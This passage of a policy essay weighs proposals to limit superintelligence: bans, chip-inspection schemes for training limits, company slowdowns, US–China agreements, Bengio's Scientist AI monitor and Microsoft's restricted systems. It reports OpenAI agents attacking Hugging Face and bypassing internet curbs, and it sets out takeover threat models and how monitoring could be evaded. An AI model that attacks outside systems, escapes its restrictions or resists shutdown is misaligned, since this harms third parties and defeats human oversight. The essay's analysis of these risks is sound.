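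The Swiss centre's supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 chips roughly equivalent to H100s. That is about 0.6 per cent of the compute OpenAI was using in December 2025, and scientists in many other fields also need Alps. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip matched an H100, five sites would have less than a third of OpenAI's 2025 total. Newer chips would raise that share, but OpenAI is also buying newer chips. The fund is about 3 per cent of what four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

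Public laboratories therefore look unlikely to overtake the companies, but they could be more useful for checking the companies' claims. Marciniak points out that universities without large computers can't reproduce or challenge what a company says about its best systems, and that free credits from a cloud company leave researchers dependent on a business they may need to criticise. A public data centre where independent experts could test a frontier model would cost far less than one built to train it. Independent testing matters to the assumption that nobody stops a dangerous system in time, because a regulator can't act on a danger that only the developer can measure.

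Vincent and colleagues doubt that openness alone would spread power, since those with the most capital can do the most with public information or an open model. They would prefer groups of producers to hold some information and release it with conditions, perhaps free to everyone except the market leaders. That could help a project like Apertus if a publishers' group gave Apertus material that the group sold to Google.

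### If systems need less human data

All data measures could become less effective as systems learn from their own experience. Training a model on its own automatically checked attempts at mathematics, for example, doesn't require writers' permission. Copyright is therefore probably the wrong law for preventing a superintelligence.

People still have some bargaining power, because a system that learns to persuade or care for people needs records of how they respond. Copyright wouldn't cover most of those records, but privacy law might, or a users' group might bargain over them. Vincent and colleagues include chatbot users' records among the things people could bargain over.

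Human data is also useful for testing AI systems. Suppose a hospital keeps the records of 1,000 past patients away from every AI company. It can show a system the patients' symptoms and compare the system's advice with what happened to them. If the system had trained on those records, a high score might only mean that it had memorized them. Vincent and colleagues argue that regulators and independent groups need such private information to assess powerful systems, and that they would lose it if AI companies came to own everything. So control over data could help people decide whether to trust a machine, even if it no longer helped them prevent one from being built.

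An AI that learns from experience trains on millions of its own attempts instead of text, and those attempts take compute. Rules on chips and data centres would then matter more, and rules on data less.

### Whether sharing makes misuse easier

Spreading AI more widely could help the rare person who wants to cause mass death, but the proposals add to that danger to very different degrees. Paying authors does not give such a person any new capability. Under the Google judgment, only approved companies receive search records, and they must pass audits and reapply every year. Apertus is open to everyone, but an attacker would be much more likely to choose a newer open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, so withdrawing Apertus would barely hinder an attacker.

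The objection is strongest against publishing the parameters of a public frontier model. A public laboratory could instead keep the model on its own computers, where staff could check who was using it and cut off anyone who tried to design a pathogen. But somebody would then have to decide who gets access. If a government made that decision alone, it could keep the best system for itself, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear a coup leader would. Giving universities, courts and opposition parties their own guaranteed access would make that harder, but it would also mean more people could leak or misuse the model.

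## Proposals that limit or redesign superintelligence

Sharing data and compute more widely would change who controls advanced AI, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building a superintelligence. Some people want to ban superintelligence, others want to slow its development, and a few researchers are designing systems that couldn't or wouldn't rule humanity.

### Calls for a ban

On 22 October 2025, hundreds of scientists and public figures signed the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell among the first signatories,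 along with five Nobel laureates, Prince Harry and the conservative broadcaster Steve Bannon. Yuval Noah Harari also signed, and by July 2026 the statement had over 71,000 signatures.

Russell said the proposal wasn't a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice, the prohibition could last forever, because scientists may never reach the required consensus on superintelligence. Russell and LeCun, for example, disagreed about whether a robot told to fetch coffee would resist being switched off. The signatories also didn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

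The institute published a poll of American adults alongside the appeal. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 per cent thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, another 34 per cent wanted proof of safety and control first, and 5 per cent favoured unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarised this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which doesn't follow, because someone can want strict rules and still want their country to build it first.

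Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a complete halt to the development of superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect that training would give a superintelligence unintended goals, and that it would pursue them by taking the resources people need to live. Engineers normally find such faults by trial and error, but in this case they could safely test their methods only on systems too weak to take over. If the methods then failed on a system strong enough to take over, engineers would have no chance to try again.

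That last point is hard to answer, but it doesn't by itself justify the near certainty in the book's title. Some wrong goals are harmless, as Thorstad's green tea example illustrates. There may also be a long period in which systems can do serious damage but are too weak to win, and developers could learn a lot from it. Still, a reader who gave the book's conclusion a 10 per cent chance could reasonably support a halt.

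In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent American ban on superintelligence, along with a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their plan, included in its definition of superintelligence any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which arguably describes existing chatbots. The definition narrowed within weeks. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it covered systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison.

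The call grew louder after Alexandr Wang warned on 22 November against a "handover" of society to AI. Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, who agreed with the warning but complained that Wang hadn't proposed that Meta slow down or that the government step in. Fithian proposed stopping the training of frontier models immediately and negotiating with China to make the halt international. Sanders asked the "new Democratic majority" elected that month to pass a ban, and on 2 December he called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate (Hindustan Times, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). President Trump has resisted stronger oversight and could veto the bill.

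An effective worldwide ban would prevent a superintelligence from seizing power or receiving it from people who trusted its advice. It wouldn't stop people from handing decisions to weaker systems, or stop a government from using today's AI to control its citizens. An American ban without a treaty would leave every other country free to keep working on superintelligence.

### How inspectors could check a limit on training

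Nobody can test a system for superintelligence before training it, so a ban needs something inspectors can measure in advance. The usual choice is the number of calculations in a training run. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

An H100 chip does roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second during training. A run of 10^25 calculations that lasts 100 days (8.64 million seconds) therefore needs about 2,900 chips:

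10^25 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2,900

Such a run can't take place on a laptop, and the chips come from very few factories. Inspectors could use this in three stages:

1. They count advanced chips as they leave the factory and follow each sale.
2. Owners register where their chips are and allow visits.
3. The chips keep records of what they do. Yonadav Shavit, in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), suggested that chips occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer later gives inspectors a record of the whole run, and the inspectors repeat small parts of it to see whether they get the same fingerprints.

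Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip to detect a forbidden training run. If 2,900 out of a million registered chips took part in one, and a check always revealed this, checking about 1,030 chips at random would give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 2,900 (1 − 0.9971^1030 ≈ 0.95).

Random checks don't work on chips that nobody registered. The estimated 100,000-plus chips smuggled into China in 2024 would be enough for more than 30 such runs at once if they were as fast as H100s. Companies can also rent chips abroad. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that on 16 November the United States tightened its export rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It is an export control rather than a safety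 measure, but inspectors enforcing a halt would also have to deal with the fact that a computer's registered address doesn't identify who is using it.

Better algorithms would weaken the limit even if no chip went missing. Training becomes about three times as efficient each year. If that continued, the chips needed to reach the same ability in a 100-day run would fall quickly:

| Years after setting the limit | Calculations needed | H100s needed |
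|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 2,900 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 960 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 320 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 110 |

Inspectors would have to lower the limit each year and monitor more data centres, including smaller ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would start with a very low limit, with international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the best chips of 2024. Eight H100s would need about a century to complete 10^25 calculations. They would also outlaw publishing research that makes training more efficient and, as a last resort, have countries destroy illegal data centres. Their plan deals with the problem in the table, but it would put many university laboratories under inspection and limit what scientists may publish.

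Reinforcement learning is also hard for inspectors to identify, because a system that learns by attempting millions of problems spends much of its time writing answers, which can look like ordinary customer use. A developer could spread the attempts across many sites and call them a chatbot service. Inspectors would need to see what happened to the answers afterwards, but companies would regard that information as a trade secret, and armies would regard it as a military secret.

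A limit on new training also does not affect models that people have already downloaded. Phillips (2026) reports in *Call Me A Radical* that on 1 December Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters, and invited users to modify it.

An inspection authority that knew where every advanced chip was and decided who could train AI systems would be well placed to keep the best system for itself. A halt meant to prevent a machine from taking power could therefore help a government use one to rule, unless rival countries shared control of the inspections and no government could exempt its own laboratories.

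### Slowing down

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators without waiting for its rivals.

Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, went further. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, which had helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security problems. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

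The more original proposal is a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work during that time. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier laboratory to wait 60 to 90 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

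The comparison is good because a fixed wait has little effect on slow progress but a large effect on runaway progress. Suppose each model helps to build the next in half the time, so that generations take 12 months, then 6, then 3 and so on. Without a wait, an unlimited number of generations would arrive within two years. A 60-day wait before each model could help build its successor would allow at most about six generations a year, and a 14-day wait would allow up to 26. If generations otherwise took four months each, a 14-day wait would add at most 12 per cent to the time, and probably less because researchers could use older models while they waited.

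The rule doesn't limit how much better each generation is, and it is hard to check from outside. Forbidden research questions are harder to detect than forbidden training runs, which need thousands of chips, because they look like any other question. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. Outsiders also never saw the original start date for pretraining. *Same Song, New Ticker* does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic had told prospective investors about a delay of over a month, and false statements to investors carry legal risk.

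OpenAI has stopped work more abruptly. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, Press Trust of India reported a wider pause, to last until OpenAI was confident in additional safeguards (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. These pauses are evidence that a leading company can stop for a while without collapsing, though OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when the danger had passed.

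On the day of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Phillips reports that they also want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability. Firm limits would go further than a delay, because they could keep a system below the level at which people lost control of it. But the passages Phillips quotes contain no numbers, and "evolving" could mean that the limits rise whenever a company is ready to pass them.

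According to TheWrap, Wang told critics that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had asked all laboratories to devote the vast majority of their compute to customers instead of recursive self-improvement. If Meta used 80 per cent of its roughly one million H100 equivalents for customers, it would still have 200,000 for research, enough for about 70 of the 2,900-chip runs at once. A fixed share would also allow research to grow whenever the company bought more chips.

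Promises like these are easy to withdraw. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) notes that Anthropic pledged in 2023 to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that pauses alone bears all of the disadvantage while everyone shares the benefit, so a law that also binds its rivals would be easier to keep than a voluntary pledge.

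In the White House accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with Trump to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for them. NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An honest auditor might make a coup harder by discovering that a company was training secret loyalties into its models, but the accord doesn't stop anyone from training a superintelligence.

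### What the United States and China have agreed

A country would find it hard to sustain a slowdown if its main rival didn't join. In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Trump administration now says "superintelligence" when it means AI in general, so the name doesn't imply that either country plans to limit systems smarter than people. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel to warn each other about serious incidents.

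After Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in AI's military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a vaguer Chinese account, in which Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, with no mention of weapons.

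If both governments kept to Bessent's version, a system that took over an AI company would have more trouble getting control of an army. The incident channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway system for an attack by the other. Neither measure limits training or restrains a government that wants to use AI against its own people. Human involvement may also provide very little protection if an officer has thirty seconds to approve a machine's plan and no other source of information.

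### What a halt or slowdown would cost

The usual objection is that rivals would take the lead. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American laboratories are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is about 12 to 23 per cent of the lead over China. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so Anthropic's American competitors aren't waiting either. If only the United States stopped for a year, Chinese companies would probably catch up with its existing models, though their small share of the world's compute would make it harder for them to get far ahead.

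This is a good argument against stopping alone for a long time, but not against a joint halt. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety company, told Common Dreams that China worries about existential risk too and that giving up on an agreement early is a "loser attitude". Xi's remarks in Shenzhen mildly support his view. A joint halt would still need each side to believe the other wasn't training in secret, and gaps in chip inspection make that difficult.

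Another objection is that established companies would write rules that kept newcomers out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, makes this objection to Amodei's plan and adds that nobody would supervise the officials who could switch AI off. The worry about newcomers seems stronger for licences and safety paperwork, which cost a small company proportionately more, than for a waiting period only for the most advanced models. A waiting period slows the leaders and gives others time to catch up. His worry about officials is more serious, because they would need supervision for the same reason chip inspectors would.

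A halt would also delay any good a superintelligence might do. Supporters of faster development expect it to cure diseases and make energy plentiful. If it could prevent a tenth of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Counting only people alive now, the delay would still save more lives than were lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million divided by 8 billion). Hinton puts the chance of AI causing extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, so removing a hundredth of that risk would be enough. But the delay might not reduce the risk at all if nobody learned how to control AI during that year.

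Many of those benefits may not need a superintelligence. Several signatories of the 2025 appeal want AI tools that do specific jobs, such as developing drugs. But laboratories increasingly get such results from general models. A law would have to allow systems that can design a medicine while forbidding any that can run a coup, even though both might start from the same model.

Others think the danger isn't real. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein responded to the debate over Wang's post with "There is no risk superintelligence is coming", and blamed "technofascists" instead of software. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, dismissed AI's existential risk in 2025. AI's progress in mathematics in 2026 makes confident dismissal harder to defend, though it doesn't establish that a machine could run a country. If Prescod-Weinstein is right, a ban on superintelligence would cost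 almost nothing, because it would forbid something nobody could build, but a pause on all advanced AI would still be expensive. Neither policy would resolve her concern about human rulers, because neither would take existing AI away from them.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio hopes to build AI that is intelligent but has no goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, describes a design called Scientist AI, which has two parts. One produces theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each theory is. The other uses those theories to answer questions and gives its answers as probabilities.

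Suppose one theory, with a probability of 99 per cent, implies that releasing a modified bacterium would cause no serious harm, while another, with a probability of 1 per cent, implies a 50 per cent chance of serious harm. Scientist AI would estimate the chance of harm at 0.5 per cent (0.01 × 0.5), whereas a system that relied only on the more probable theory would estimate it at zero. Bengio and colleagues want the system to account for uncertainty about which theory is right because an overconfident system is most dangerous when it's wrong.

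Training would reward Scientist AI for explaining data, not for the effects of its answers, so it would gain nothing by giving a false answer that kept it switched on. It would also treat human writing as evidence about the writer. Given a threatening email, it would try to explain why someone wrote it, whereas a model that imitates people may continue the email in the same style.

One proposed use of Scientist AI is to supervise ordinary agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm, and a program would block the action if that chance was above a limit. The limit would have to be extremely low. If agents took a million actions a day, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster that day would be about 63 per cent.

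The 2025 paper proposes a research plan and doesn't report a working Scientist AI. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero that year to develop one. Nobody can calculate the probability of every theory that might explain the world, so a real version would need approximations, and these could leave out the theory that mattered.

The main objection to Bengio's design is that it's easy to turn a predictor into an agent. Someone could ask which message would be most likely to win a general's support for a coup, send it, describe the reply and ask again. A short program could repeat these steps without a person. The design might stop a system from seizing power for its own purposes, but a would-be dictator could still use the system to seize power. The design might even make a handover more likely, because people would have good reason to trust an honest forecaster with no interests of its own. It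 also wouldn't stop companies from building ordinary agents, which customers may prefer because they do the work instead of only answering questions.

### Microsoft's humanist superintelligence

In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to build what he called humanist superintelligence. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems aimed at particular problems, such as diagnosis or clean energy, with restrictions on their autonomy. Suleyman wants AI to remain "subordinate" and "controllable". Hinton's maternal machine would be neither, because it would care for people without taking their orders.

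Suleyman's main evidence is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system that solved 85 per cent of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with about 20 per cent for doctors. In it, a language model plays a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and challenge each other's conclusions. The comparison overstates the system's advantage, because the doctors in the study had to work without colleagues, textbooks or search engines.

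The result is good evidence that AI can be very useful in one field, but it doesn't test whether people can control a superintelligence. MAI-DxO also runs on general models, including OpenAI's. Its medical focus comes from the task and the software around the model, and someone else could give the same model a different task. Suleyman also plans an AI companion for everyone that would help with learning, work and daily life, so his plans aren't limited to a single field.

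He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter. Every laboratory would have to contain such a system continually. He also admits that companies with fewer restrictions might develop their systems faster.

If the restrictions held, they would make a seizure much less likely, because a diagnostic system without access to other computers has few ways to take over anything. They would do little to prevent a handover. Doctors would probably stop checking the answers of a system that is right four times as often as they are. A country could also hand its hospitals, courts and tax office to three separate systems, none of them a general superintelligence. Microsoft would decide how strict the restrictions were, and could loosen them if a rival's less restricted system sold better.
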